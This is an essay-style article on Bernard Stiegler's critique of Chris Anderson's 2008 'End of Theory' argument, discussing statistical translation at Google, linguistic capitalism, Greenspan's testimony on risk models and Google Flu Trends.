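# Bernard Stiegler's critique of Chris Anderson's "The End of Theory" and big data

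## Anderson's 2008 essay and the vocabulary of Stiegler's reply

Big data usually means very large collections of digital records that computers analyse automatically, often in real time. Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of the American technology magazine *Wired*, published the essay *The End of Theory* on 23 June 2008. He argued that scientists with enough data could stop framing hypotheses and building models, and let statistics find the patterns (Anderson 2008). Theory here means an account of why things happen as they do, which people can state, criticise and apply to new cases. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) returned to the essay repeatedly from 2015 on. He thought that Anderson had described a real development, the automation of analysis, but had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

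### Anderson's argument

Anderson opens with the statistician George Box's maxim that "all models are wrong, but some are useful." He argues that scientists accepted wrong models because they had no other way to explain the world, and that companies like Google no longer have to because of the scale of their data. At the scale of petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), he says, nobody can picture the data as a whole, so we have to treat them mathematically first and find a context for them later.

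Anderson's evidence comes from Google. The company ranks web pages by the statistics of the links that lead to them, and its engineers do not need to know why one page is better than another. It also matches advertisements to pages without knowing anything about either, and translates between languages that it does not "know". Anderson quickly extends this to people in general, arguing that we can discard linguistics, sociology and psychology because it is enough to track what people do without asking why they do it.

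Anderson's real target is science. Scientists learn early that correlation is not causation and that they must find the mechanism connecting two things before drawing conclusions. Anderson says this rule exists because a correlation may be a coincidence, and he thinks petabytes of data remove that danger: "Correlation is enough." He adds that the older method was already in trouble. In his account, Newton's physics was a crude approximation, quantum mechanics is probably another, and physicists have drifted into speculation because the experiments that could refute their theories cost too much. He says the account of dominant and recessive genes taught in school has turned out to be an even greater simplification than Newton's physics.

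Anderson works through only one scientific success, J. Craig Venter's shotgun sequencing, in which machines read DNA in fragments and computers piece them together. Venter began sequencing the ocean in 2003 and the air in 2005, and found thousands of unknown species. Anderson readily admits that Venter cannot say what these species look like or how they live, and that for each he has only a stretch of DNA unlike any other in the database. But Anderson writes that Venter has advanced biology more than anyone else of his generation. The example's reliance on existing theory weakens it. To take an unfamiliar sequence for a new species, one must already believe that organisms carry DNA and that differences in DNA distinguish species. Venter's guesses about how a species gets its energy also depend on what biologists have learned about its relatives.

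Anderson concludes that the sequence "hypothesize, model, test" is becoming obsolete, and that science can advance without coherent models, unified theories or any account of mechanisms.

Anderson's essay makes two claims, and much of the later quarrel comes from confusing them. The weak claim is that a system can predict or sort successfully even if nobody can explain why it works. The strong claim is that science no longer needs explanation. Anderson's Google cases support only the weak claim. An advertiser who wants clicks doesn't need to know why people click, but it does not follow that a biologist can also do without explanation, and the Venter example is too thin to show it.

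### The first replies

Scientists replied within days. In a blog post also titled *The End of Theory* (2008), the machine-learning researcher Fernando Pereira asked where Anderson thought the statistical algorithms came from. Without constraints in the underlying statistical model, he wrote, the patterns "would be mere coincidences". For example, a thousand unrelated variables make 499,500 pairs. If an analyst accepts any correlation that would occur by chance one time in a thousand, about 500 of those pairs will pass. Big data brings more records, which let the analyst set a stricter test, but it also brings more variables, and so more pairs to try.

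Anderson quoted Peter Norvig, Google's research director, as updating Box's maxim to "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." Norvig replied in *All we want are the facts, ma'am*: "That's a silly statement, I didn't say it, and I disagree with it." He reports that a *Wired* fact-checker had asked him about a similar sentence before publication, and that he had answered with Box's original words. In his talk, he had argued that if a model is going to be wrong anyway, one may as well let a computer learn it quickly from data instead of having a person derive it laboriously.

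Norvig disagrees because even simple predictions from data rely on a theory. If a coin comes up heads 513 times in 1,000 throws, predicting a 51.3 per cent chance of heads on the next throw assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the coin does not respond to, say, the price of gold. A spelling corrector built from data also assumes that words follow one another with stable probabilities and that people make small slips more often than large ones. Norvig grants that Anderson spotted an important change. He doubts that anyone will find laws as short as *F = ma* in messy domains, especially those involving people, and he recommends flexible models that follow dense data closely. He thinks Anderson should have written about how hard it can be to understand what such a model implies.

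Part of this dispute is about the word "model". Anderson mostly means a system that scientists picture in their minds, while Norvig means any mathematical structure with assumptions in it. In Norvig's sense, nobody has ever analysed data without a model, so the essay's boldest phrase is false. But the assumptions in a spelling corrector do not explain why people misspell, and someone could accept everything Pereira and Norvig say and still hold that science can do without explanations.

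Two other replies address that point. The computer scientist Edward Felten, writing on 26 June in Princeton CITP's *The End of Theory?*, objected that Anderson had misunderstood the rule about correlation. Enough data can rule out chance, but it doesn't show which kind of causation is involved. If people who eat spinach have stronger muscles, spinach may build muscle. Or people in poor health may be weak and also dislike spinach, perhaps because it harms them, in which case advising everyone to eat it would do damage. Or some syndrome may cause both the weakness and the dislike, and would then be the thing to study. One reader of the post answered that statisticians eliminate such cases by controlling for other variables, which takes more data but no theory. But choosing which variables to control for still requires an idea of what might cause what.

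In *What Good is a Theory?*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2008) points out that Isaac Newton could derive the rules of planetary motion that Johannes Kepler had only posited. Kepler found three such rules in Tycho Brahe's records of the planets, including that a planet's period grows as the three-halves power of its distance from the Sun. For a circular orbit, this rule follows from equating the Sun's pull, *GMm/r²*, with the force that keeps a planet on its circle, *4π²mr/T²*, which gives *T² = 4π²r³/GM*. Because the formula includes the Sun's mass, *M*, it also works for Jupiter's moons if one substitutes Jupiter's mass. Carroll concedes that simple models of noisy data will sometimes be impossible to find, but he does not think this is a reason to stop looking: "Theory is understanding, and understanding our world is what science is all about."

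Felten's argument seems stronger because it assumes less. Carroll relies on a view about what science is for, which a reader who wants only predictions can reject. Felten shows that even someone with no interest in understanding needs to know causes in order to change something. "Defining the Scientific method", a 2009 editorial in *Nature Methods*, was more cautious. It asked whether producing lists of parts and correlations without functional models counts as science, and answered, on the usual definition, "a qualified no".

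Anderson may not have believed his essay's thesis. When Norvig met him later that summer and asked about the article, Anderson told him, "I was going for a reaction." The position has persisted nonetheless. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, a 2024 paper, describes a "theory-free ideal" that has spread with machine learning through data-driven research. Its adherents seldom argue for it, but it shows in the way they describe their methods. Stiegler's critique, which he pursued for years, does not depend on Anderson's sincerity, because Stiegler (2015), in *La Société automatique*, treats the essay's noisy assertions as a symptom of an economy geared toward making everything calculable.

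### Stiegler's terms

Stiegler became known for *Technics and Time*, three volumes published in French between 1994 and 2001. All his work is based on the idea that human beings evolve by making organs outside their bodies, from flint tools to computers, and that their knowledge is partly held in these objects. His reply to Anderson relies on four of his terms.

*Tertiary retention* is memory stored outside the mind in a made object. The word "retention" comes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, and Stiegler (2020), in *Nanjing Lectures 2016–2019*, explains it to his students using the lecture they are hearing as an example. To follow a sentence, a listener must hold on to its first words while the later ones arrive; this is primary retention. Secondary retention is what the listener remembers afterwards. These memories influence what he notices in the next lecture, which is why two people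 in the same room hear different things. Lecture notes are tertiary retention, as is a database of search queries. The notes stay the same on the page, but a student who rereads them a week later may interpret them differently.

Stiegler condenses this into a formula, A = R3 (R/P), where attention (A) is an arrangement of memories (R) and expectations (P) through external records (R3). The formula can't be used for calculation, but it expresses his premise that a change in the records people keep will change what they can attend to.

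*Grammatization* means breaking a continuous flow into separate units that people can store and reproduce. Stiegler took the word from Sylvain Auroux, a historian of the language sciences, who used it for the appearance of alphabetic writing. An alphabet cuts speech into a few dozen letters. Stiegler extends the word to all human movement and behaviour. A machine tool reproduces gestures, a photograph or sound recording reproduces what people see or hear, and digital systems reproduce steps of analysis. A phone that turns a walk into a count of paces is a small example.

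*Proletarianization* is the loss of knowledge that occurs when people's knowledge passes into a machine or system and they do not take it back in. Dillet (2017), in *Proletarianization, Deproletarianization, and the Rise of the Amateur*, stresses that the word describes a condition rather than a particular class, and that it applies to anyone who has lost knowledge, whoever owns the machines. An example is a shopkeeper who used to add up prices in his head and now reads the total off the till. Putting knowledge outside the head is harmless in itself, and Stiegler, in *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, holds that no knowledge could exist otherwise. The harm comes when people stop taking that knowledge back in. A pupil who only ever uses a calculator, for instance, never takes in the method of long division, as he would by learning it from a book. Wealth is no protection, so Stiegler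 can count even Alan Greenspan, the former head of the American central bank, among the proletarianized. Dillet complains, however, that Stiegler hardly discusses the Marxist theme of alienation, which makes it hard to tell where alienation ends and proletarianization begins.

Stiegler considers every technology, including the internet, a *pharmakon*, the Greek word for something that is both a poison and a remedy. Writing allows one generation to hand its knowledge to the next, but Socrates feared that people who relied on it would stop exercising their memories. Similarly, a phone's contact list keeps hundreds of numbers safe, and its owner no longer knows any of them by heart. Stiegler disagrees with Marx because he thinks people can use knowledge to fight the poison but can never eliminate it.

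### The three losses

Stiegler uses these terms to describe three losses of knowledge, one in each century. In the nineteenth century, workers lost their know-how (*savoir-faire*) to machines built to reproduce their gestures. In the twentieth, consumers lost their knowledge of how to live (*savoir-vivre*) to broadcast media, above all television. In the twenty-first, digital systems are taking away theoretical knowledge, the kind scientists have.

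The middle step concerns knowledge of how to live, by which Stiegler means what parents pass on to a child, each in their own way, and what the child later passes on to others. Mass media compete for the attention this depends on, and they have targeted younger and younger audiences, from adolescents in the 1960s to infants by the end of the century, through special channels such as Baby First.

The scheme divides the history too neatly. Dillet finds mixed forms through the second half of the twentieth century and then an intensification of what was already there, with no radical break before the last stage. The evidence for the stages is also uneven. For the first, Stiegler can draw on Marx's account of skill passing from the worker into the machine. For the third, he cites Anderson when he says that theory itself has come to seem obsolete. If Anderson was exaggerating for effect, the third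 stage needs support from what scientists actually do with their data.

### Where Stiegler answers Anderson

Stiegler's fullest reply to Anderson is in *La Société automatique*, published in English in 2016 as *Automatic Society*. Its introduction begins with the four months between Anderson's essay and 23 October 2008, when Greenspan testified to Congress about the financial crisis. Stiegler's summary of the essay is not quite accurate, because he says Anderson reasons about Google, language and epidemiology, but the essay does not discuss epidemiology.

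Stiegler discusses the essay at length in his second chapter. He sees three possible results if Anderson is right. Science might become a closed automatic system and cease to be knowledge. It might remain knowledge but no longer need scientists, just as a drone needs an operator but no soldier. Or there might be no science left, only a state of affairs that machines maintain by capturing data. Stiegler ascribes the last view to Anderson, who by then ran a company that made drones. But Anderson wrote that science can advance without explanations, and he praised Venter for advancing it, so the disappearance of science is Stiegler's own inference from Anderson's position. In the same chapter Stiegler discusses two of Anderson's early critics, Carroll and the technology writer Kevin Kelly. He adds to Carroll's formula that theory is understanding by saying that doing science also means seeking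 to be caught off guard, as the people who talked with Socrates were.

Stiegler made the argument most briefly, in two sentences, in a lecture at Durham University in January 2015. He said that Anderson made "a serious mistake", because knowledge is an open system and closing an open system leads to its disappearance (Stiegler 2015). The argument draws on entropy, which measures disorder in physics and which Stiegler extends to mean the levelling of differences. Its opposite, negentropy, is the production of new order or diversity. In his view, knowledge stays open because people who have it can break with their own routines, and full automation would take that capacity away. An isolated physical system does run down, but in the lecture Stiegler only asserts, and does not show, that a closed body of knowledge would do the same.

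Stiegler returned to Anderson in lectures at Nanjing from 2016, chiefly the second and third of that year, and in the essay "For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society", published in 2019. Long passages of the essay match the lectures almost word for word, so the two can be treated as one statement of his argument, though the lectures define terms more plainly.

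## Google's translation service and the argument about understanding and reason

Stiegler dwells on Anderson's remark that Google translates languages without "knowing" them, because he thinks the questions it raises apply to every kind of knowledge. He opens *La Société automatique* by granting that Anderson had shown that Google's services work without reference to any theory of language. This concedes too much, because the system Anderson was writing about did contain such a theory, though a crude one.

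### How the 2008 system worked

Until 2007 Google relied mostly on Systran, a commercial program whose rules linguists had written by hand. Google then switched to a statistical method. Engineers collected texts that people had already translated, such as the records of the United Nations and the European Parliament, and software matched the sentences in the two versions. The software then counted how often each short phrase in one language corresponded to each phrase in the other. It also used a far larger quantity of text in the target language alone to count which words tend to follow which.

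To translate a French sentence *f*, the program compared possible English sentences *e*. In the simplest version of the method, it chose the one with the highest value of

P(f | e) × P(e)

The first factor comes from the translated texts and measures how likely the French sentence is, given that English sentence. The second measures how likely the English sentence is to occur at all.

In *salade d'avocat*, *avocat* can mean either "lawyer" or "avocado". If translators have used *avocat* nine times in ten for each of these English words, the first factor is the same for "lawyer salad" and "avocado salad". The second factor is much higher for "avocado salad", because English writers mention it often and lawyer salad hardly ever, so the program gets the right answer without any information about food or courts.

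Google's service translates with a statistical model, however, and the model contains assumptions about language. One is that a program can cut a sentence into phrases of a few words and translate it more or less piece by piece. Another is that a word depends mainly on the few words before it. Both assumptions fail regularly in German. *Er schlug dem Ausschuss nach langer Debatte eine Pause vor* means "After a long debate he suggested a break to the committee". German splits the verb, and without the *vor* at the end, *schlug* means "hit". A program that looks at a few words at a time may well translate the opening as "He hit the committee", an error any linguist could have predicted.

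The system also depended on people who knew both languages. Stiegler quotes Kevin Kelly's report that Norvig once boasted to him that nobody working on Google's Chinese translator spoke Chinese. This may have been true of the engineers, but they fed the system the work of translators who spoke it very well. Engineers also tuned such programs by scoring the output against further human translations. Anderson's claim that Google could translate Klingon into Farsi as easily as French into German also depends on human work, since he adds "given equal corpus data", and people would first have to write the Klingon texts. Google began to replace the phrase counts with neural networks in 2016, but these too learned from human translations.

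### Linguistic capitalism

Stiegler relies on Frédéric Kaplan's *Linguistic Capitalism and Algorithmic Mediation* (2014) to explain Google's commercial interest in language. Kaplan explains that Google, which took in $50 billion in 2012, makes its money by auctioning words. An advertiser picks a keyword, such as "vacation", and sets the most they will pay per click. Google multiplies this bid by a quality score from 1 to 10, based partly on how often people click on the advertisement. A $1 bid with a score of 9 therefore beats a $2 bid with a score of 4. Google ran such an auction at every search, about three billion times a day in 2012. Prices followed events outside the company, so the price of "snowboarding" varied with the season and that of "gold" with people's sense of the financial crisis.

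Kaplan points out that few advertisers bid on misspelled words, so when Google corrects a search, it turns worthless words into ones it can sell. When it completes a half-typed sentence, it steers the writer towards a more regular phrase. Kaplan does not accuse the company of deliberately favouring expensive words, and his argument doesn't depend on its doing so.

Stiegler objects to the averaging. He compares Google's spelling corrector to the "average man" of Adolphe Quételet, the nineteenth-century Belgian statistician, who thought the most beautiful face was the average of all the faces in a population. Stiegler argues that languages change because some people depart from the norm and others copy them. A system that nudges everyone towards the most common usage removes these departures before others can adopt them. It also bypasses schools, where teachers have long passed on reasoned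 views about good usage, and translators, who in Stiegler's view always have to interpret.

In the interview *Digital knowledge, obsessive computing, short-termism and need for a negentropic Web*, Stiegler (2016) credits Kaplan with showing that Google's linguistic capitalism eliminates the exceptions from which languages evolve. But Kaplan had only called a drift towards regular language "a reasonable hypothesis", and only when looking at autocompletion in isolation. He adds that programs increasingly learn from text that other programs have written or altered, such as spam, machine translations and automatic summaries, and that their odd phrasings may come back to people as suggestions. He wonders whether something like a pidgin or a creole could emerge. A creole is a new language with its own rules, so his conjecture counts against Stiegler's claim that language is being levelled as much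 as for it.

A later article, *A critique of linguistic capitalism*, argues that selling words gives Google unprecedented control over them, and so influence over wider public discussion. This criticism would apply even if people's writing remained as varied as before.

### Understanding and reason

Stiegler's general argument uses two terms from Kant. As he reads Kant, the understanding analyses and classifies, while reason draws things together and judges. He never sets the argument out in order, but one can assemble it from the book, the Nanjing lectures and the essay on automatic society:

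1. Analysis works on stored traces. Nobody could count in thousands without a system of numerals outside the head, and once people had written down rules for handling numerals, they could apply the rules without thinking about them.
2. Algorithms now carry out this analysis. They make new digital records out of old ones and sort them into categories.
3. They do so far faster than people can deliberate.
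4. Decisions therefore go through before anybody has reasoned about them.
5. Nobody can delegate to such a system the choice between interpretations or the invention of new categories.

Stiegler concludes that automation can push theory aside but cannot do what theory does. He combines the third and fourth steps in the Nanjing lectures, where he says the sheer speed of the automated understanding makes it possible to short-circuit reason. He states the fifth step most plainly in the essay.

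Stiegler argues that machines have automated the understanding. Algorithms do the sorting, and often do it well. He does not think anyone has automated reason, but people stop using it because the result arrives before they have asked a question.

For example, Stiegler's word *droit* can mean "law" or "right", and a statistical program will output whichever is statistically more likely. His English translator, Daniel Ross, writes "law", which connects the argument to courts and constitutions, whereas "right" would have connected it to what entitles anyone to a claim. A translator who weighs the two is deciding what the argument is about. Someone who pastes the French into a translation program sees only one of the words and has no reason to suspect there was a choice.

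### Fact and law

Stiegler calls Anderson mistaken but also describes the loss of theoretical knowledge as already under way. He reconciles these claims by distinguishing between fact and law (*fait* and *droit*), as Kant did. Kant took the distinction from the lawyers of his day, who asked separately what had happened and by what right.

Stiegler accepts that theory is losing its place in practice, because people increasingly act on correlations that nobody has explained. But this does not settle what is valid. If every office in a city began signing machine-translated contracts without reading them, the translations would be no more accurate than before. Stiegler argues that each discipline has criteria its members use to turn empirical findings into theoretical ones, and that a science advances when somebody invents new criteria. He faults Anderson for treating a state of affairs as if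 nobody could get beyond it.

Anderson could reply that he called correlation good enough because it works, not because companies use it. But someone still has to decide what counts as working. Engineers in 2008 commonly scored a translation by how many words and short phrases it shared with a human one, and a translation that drops a single "not" can still score very well on that measure. They could not learn from more data of the same kind whether such an error was acceptable. Stiegler is therefore right that the standard has to come from somewhere other than the record of what happens. This establishes less than he wants, however, because a person can set a standard for good translation without any account of how language works.

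Kelly objected to Anderson on different grounds. He suspected that Google's systems did have an implicit model, contained in the workings that produce the answers and perhaps beyond the understanding of the people who built them. He conceded that there might be no point in extracting the model, since the answers were good. He thought Anderson should have announced a beginning rather than an end, and that the rest of science would become valuable mainly for asking good questions.

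Stiegler takes this further, though he admits that Kelly might not follow him. He writes that if a hidden theory lies behind every automated finding, then a law lies behind every fact. He is playing on the French verb *exciper*, a legal term for pleading an exception. In his view, science claims the right to plead an exception against nearly all the facts.

The conclusion doesn't follow. A model hidden in software is one more fact about the software, and it may be false, as the assumption about neighbouring words is for German verbs. Kelly's point helps Stiegler in a more modest way. Once people find the hidden model and state it, critics can argue about it, and it starts to deserve the name of theory. Kelly thought finding the model was optional. The mistranslation in which a committee gets hit is a reason to side with Stiegler, since nobody can say when such an error will recur without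 knowing what the program assumes.

### Problems with the argument

Stiegler simplifies Kant in the Nanjing lectures when he attributes to the *Critique of Pure Reason* the view that understanding is analytic and reason synthetic. For Kant, the understanding also synthesizes. It combines what the senses deliver into objects, and Kant says it can take apart only what it has first put together. Reason then draws inferences and looks for complete explanations. If machines had taken over the understanding in Kant's sense, they would have taken over much of the synthesis too.

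Stiegler also cannot appeal to Kant's authority, because he rejects Kant's view of where categories come from. Kant held that the basic categories precede all experience, while Stiegler says in the interview that tertiary retentions produce them. In the essay, he also grants that stored records make synthesis possible as well as analysis, since they expose conflicts of interpretation. If both depend on records, that dependence cannot explain why machines should be able to take over only one of them.

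The premise about speed also needs correcting. Stiegler writes that digital systems operate four million times faster than the human nervous system. He bases this figure on the speed of signals in digital networks, about 200,000 kilometres per second, or roughly two-thirds of the speed of light. Dividing that by four million gives 50 metres per second, a reasonable speed for a nerve impulse. So he is comparing how fast signals travel, which is a poor guide to how fast a person or machine makes judgments.

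Stiegler could drop the figure and keep the premise. Three billion auctions a day come to almost 35,000 a second, too many for any committee to deliberate over each one. But people did deliberate over the rules of the auction, including what goes into the quality score, which Google keeps secret. A few employees do the reasoning in this case, so the complaint should be about who gets to take part. Translation fits the premise even less well, because the program's speed doesn't stop a diplomat from spending a whole afternoon on one machine-translated sentence.

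The argument is weakest between the fourth step and the fifth. That people bypass reason is no evidence that they could never delegate it, just as clerks who never consult their manager don't show that he is irreplaceable. Stiegler separately supports the claim by arguing that to choose is to break with an automatism and so create a bifurcation, a new direction that nobody could have calculated in advance. This comes close to making the claim true by definition, and it leaves open whether a program might produce a reading of *droit* that scholars find as good as Ross's.

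Stiegler could make a better argument from Kant's point that rules cannot tell people how to apply rules, because any such instruction would be another rule that someone had to apply. A doctor may know the whole textbook and still misjudge a patient. This argument counts against a program like Systran, which consisted largely of rules. It seems weaker against a system that learns from examples, since Kant thought that examples sharpen people's judgement.

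Stiegler's argument is stronger when he distinguishes two kinds of certification. In his terms, analytic certification is checking by rule, which machines can sometimes do. This is most advanced in mathematics, where software checks proofs line by line, including proofs that AI systems have found. Synthetic certification is the acceptance of a new category by peers, and Stiegler holds that nobody can ever delegate it to a system. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Astronomers could then check a body against the definition largely by measurement and calculation, but measurement could not determine whether they should adopt it.

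The example supports Stiegler's claim about accepting a category, but not his same claim about inventing one, because a program might propose a category that astronomers then vote for. He could answer that a program is not anyone's peer. That is a reasonable view about who should vote, but it doesn't limit what a program might propose.

### A new age of theories

Stiegler takes up the question in the title of section 29 of the book, whether this is the end of theory or a new age of theories, and argues for the new age, provided that people work for it. Digital records change what the understanding can do, as writing once did, and people then have to work out again how reason should relate to the understanding. He thinks the trouble lies in the failure of philosophers, scientists and lawyers to think about the stored traces that made algorithms possible, not in the toxicity of algorithms,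 since he considers every technique toxic. He calls the field that should study these traces "digital studies".

Automation is part of the remedy. Greek citizens practised their letters until reading became automatic, which gave them access to theoretical knowledge and let them question their other habits. In *Automatic Society*, a talk about the book, Crogan explains that for Stiegler autonomy always includes automatic elements, so the two are not opposites. Stiegler also draws on Gilbert Simondon, the French philosopher of technology, who held that a machine can replace a worker because the worker had been doing a machine's job as a carrier of tools. Losing that role may therefore make something better possible. Stiegler agrees, but criticises Simondon for never asking what harm the same machine can do.

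Stiegler made his practical proposals in the 2016 interview. He and his students practised what he called contributive categorization, in which they studied Aristotle's account of how categories arise and made their own from data. He wanted "hermeneutic communities", groups who annotate material and argue over their readings, and he wanted engineers to write algorithms that would trace the differences between them. He saw something of this in Wikipedia, where bots assist the people who write the articles. He would also have had pupils start with drawing, writing and photography and not use computers until they were 15 or 16, so that they met the media in historical order.

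The review *Proletarianisation isn't working* objects that the book does not explain how society would get from today's employment to the free, knowledge-rich work Stiegler hopes automation will allow. The interview does not fill this gap either. For translation, at least, the technical part looks manageable. A translation program of the kind used in 2008 weighed many candidate sentences and usually showed the user only the most probable. A version closer to Stiegler's ideas would show a reader that earlier translators had disagreed about how to translate *droit*, give her passages with each choice, and let her add her own reasons. The mathematics could stay largely the same, because the program already has to compare the alternatives.

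## Two failures of automated prediction: Greenspan's risk models and Google Flu Trends

Stiegler opens *Automatic Society* with two events of 2008, Anderson's essay and Greenspan's testimony to Congress. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt between the two. In Stiegler's account, Anderson announced that calculation could replace theorists, and Greenspan then had to explain what happened when bankers relied on calculation. The pairing is effective, but Greenspan described a different kind of model from the kind Anderson had in mind.

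### What Greenspan told Congress

Greenspan told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that mathematicians and finance experts had spent recent decades building a vast system for pricing and managing risk, and that one of its pricing models had won a Nobel Prize (*The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators*, printed hearing record, 2010). He said the "whole intellectual edifice" collapsed in the summer of 2007 because the data in the risk models generally covered only the previous two decades, "a period of euphoria". If the models had been fitted to periods of stress, he added, banks would have had to hold much more capital.

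A hypothetical pool of 100 mortgages shows how such data can mislead. Suppose an investor loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default, and each borrower has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting in an ordinary year. If they default independently, the chance of more than 20 defaults is about one in 50 million. But suppose house prices fall everywhere in one year out of fifty, and each borrower's chance of default rises to 25 per cent that year. The investor then loses money about one year in sixty. A twenty-year record has roughly a two-in-three chance of containing no year of falling prices, and an analyst who fits a model to that record will see no sign of the danger.

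Greenspan also blamed the market for subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit). Many lenders, and the firms that packaged the loans into securities, sold them on so quickly that they had no incentive to check their quality. From 2005, pressure to supply more of these loans destroyed lending standards, and buyers of the securities accepted the rating agencies' ratings uncritically. When the committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, pressed him about his own part, Greenspan said he had been wrong to presume that banks' self-interest would make them protect their shareholders. He said that, after forty years or more of considerable evidence for it, he had found "a flaw" in his model of how the world works, by which he meant a belief about markets rather than a computer model.

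### Was Greenspan proletarianized?

Stiegler tells the story differently in *Demain, le temps des automates et le temps de la désautomatisation*, where he reports Greenspan as answering that he no longer understood how the automated system worked and that it had escaped everyone. Stiegler concludes that Greenspan had lost all his economic knowledge to the machines, and takes this to be what Marx meant by proletarianization in 1848. In a footnote to *The Age of Disruption*, quoted in *Author Spotlight*, a review essay on the book, Stiegler adds that only algorithms could still calculate the risks and that they left nobody able to decide how much risk to take. In the Nanjing lectures, he calls the wider condition "systemic stupidity", in which automated markets and impulsive consumers drive each other on and nobody deliberates.

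Greenspan's opening statement and his answers to Waxman contain no such admission. When he said, "I still do not fully understand why it happened", he was talking about the banks' failure to protect themselves. He blamed the data in the models and did not mention their automation. He could also explain in a sentence what was wrong with the models, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of all economic knowledge.

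The case is also awkward as an answer to Anderson, because the models relied heavily on theory. The prize went in 1997 to Robert Merton and Myron Scholes for their work on pricing options, which are contracts giving someone the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. The standard version of their theory assumes that the asset's price moves in many small random steps whose typical size stays constant. It then derives the option's price from the way a trader could cancel the risk by continually buying and selling. Analysts typically estimate the size of the steps from past prices and deduce the rest. Anderson wanted science to do without models of this kind, so their failure looks more like the result of bad theory and narrow data than of missing theory. The fatal assumption in the mortgage example, that borrowers default independently, is also theoretical, and anyone who asked why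 people default would have had reason to doubt it.

Stiegler's concept fits the investors better than it fits Greenspan. As Stiegler's definition requires, the investors had left the judgement of borrowers to the rating agencies and never took it back. Greenspan told the committee that Edward Gramlich, a governor of the central bank, had warned him about predatory lending, and that he had doubted whether Gramlich's remedy would work. He seems to have trusted a theory too much.

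### Class and profit

Marxist critics object that the concept of proletarianization obscures the roles of class and profit. Manche's title, *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism*, sums up the position they find in Stiegler. If one word covers both Greenspan and an Amazon warehouse worker, it cannot distinguish those who gained from the system from those it harmed. Greenspan's testimony supports this objection. The lenders who sold bad mortgages could presumably have checked them, but they made money either way.

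Stiegler's best reply is in the same French text. He argues that from about 1980 a conservative revolution broke the bargain that gave workers part of the gains from rising productivity. Profits grew enormously at labour's expense, and consumers went into debt. Subprime loans and automated speculation then hid their insolvency until 2008. As a remedy, he proposes a "contributive income", funded by the productivity gains from automation and modelled on the French scheme that pays performing artists unemployment benefit between engagements. He wants to redistribute time for acquiring knowledge as well as money, because he thinks purchasing power alone would leave people as dependent as before.

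This answers the charge that he ignores exploitation, but not the complaint about the word. His account of 2008 is about wages, profits and debt, and all of it makes sense without the idea of lost knowledge. That idea adds something only where people had every incentive to understand and still could not, as with an investor who lost his savings on a top-rated security.

### The closed system

Stiegler offers a more general explanation for such failures in the Durham lecture, where he describes automated knowledge as a closed system and closed systems as entropic. On this account, an automated system calculates from records of past events. People act on the results, and their actions supply the next records. The system cannot give any weight to a possibility that its categories leave out, so it treats a new situation as a case of an old one. The people who might have noticed the difference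 have by then stopped looking for it.

The mortgage market behaved much like this. Favourable ratings made the securities look safe, investors demanded more of them, and lenders lowered their standards to meet the demand. The new loans were therefore unlike the loans in the data. Rising house prices kept defaults low for a while, so the latest figures seemed to confirm the models. The system received new information every day and was closed only in the sense that its designers had left out a possibility. Human judgement can fail in the same way, as Greenspan's faith in the self-interest of banks did.

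The appeal to entropy adds less than it seems to. Physicists define entropy exactly, using Boltzmann's formula *S = k log W*, where *W* is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside and *k* is a constant. Under the second law of thermodynamics, *S* does not decrease in an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. A system that physicists call "closed" can still exchange energy. The Earth is nearly closed, and forests grow on it because sunlight comes in.

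Stiegler moves from the exact sense of entropy to a figurative one within a single sentence of the lecture. He calls nineteenth-century machinery entropic because it consumed fossil fuels, and also because it standardized the work and so took away the workers' knowledge. An engineer can calculate how much entropy a burning tonne of coal produces, but nobody has a comparable calculation for a lost skill. Stiegler is using an analogy when he writes in *Demain* that a society of robots is entropic because it standardizes everything and makes life insipid.

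The other exact definition, Claude Shannon's measure of information, even points the opposite way. Shannon's formula is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where each *p* is the probability of one possible message. If writers use four synonyms equally often, *H* is 2 bits. If autocompletion pushes one of them up to 97 per cent and leaves 1 per cent for each of the others, *H* falls to about 0.24 bits. The language has become more uniform and its entropy has dropped, whereas Stiegler would say that it had risen. He concedes part of the difficulty at Durham, where he says that negentropy always depends on an observer and a place, and that the problem is how to measure it. Without a measure, he cannot use the second law to show that closed knowledge must disappear.

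The mathematics of recurrence supports Stiegler better. In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Calude and Longo (2016) ask whether an analyst could predict events by waiting for the past to repeat itself. Stiegler had already cited the mathematician Giuseppe Longo's notion of "anti-entropy" at Durham, and the two later wrote together. Henri Poincaré had proved that a large class of systems almost certainly return close to any earlier state. But Mark Kac later showed that the average wait is the inverse of that state's probability. If 100 balls start in one of two urns, and each second a randomly chosen ball switches urns, all 100 will be back in the first urn after 2¹⁰⁰ seconds on average, about three trillion times the age of the universe.

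In a system with many variables, then, an analyst will hardly ever find a past state close enough to the present one to base a prediction on. This makes precise the claim that a system cannot handle new situations by recalculating its own past. The argument is limited, however, because useful prediction often needs only a few regular cycles. Calude and Longo themselves note that by about 1200, centuries before Newton, some astronomers could reliably predict solar eclipses.

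### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches. It is a better test of Anderson's argument than the risk models, because its makers chose the search terms by correlation. Stiegler may also have had it in mind when he credited Anderson with remarks on epidemiology, although Google launched it only in November 2008, more than four months after Anderson's essay appeared.

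Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues, from Google and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). The CDC gathers figures from doctors on the share of visits that are for flu-like illness, but publishes them a week or two late. Ginsberg's team took the 50 million most common American searches and compared the weekly frequency of each with the CDC's figures in nine regions. They ranked the searches by how well they matched, then added them to a model from the top down. The fit was best with 45. The model itself was one line:

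logit(*I*) = β₀ + β₁ logit(*Q*)

Here *I* is the share of doctor visits, *Q* is the share of searches that used one of the 45 terms, and logit(*p*) means ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The team estimated the two β values by fitting the line to past data, then tested the model on weeks from 2007 and 2008 that it had left out of the fitting. The estimates correlated with the CDC's figures at 0.97 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match, and Google could produce them within about a day.

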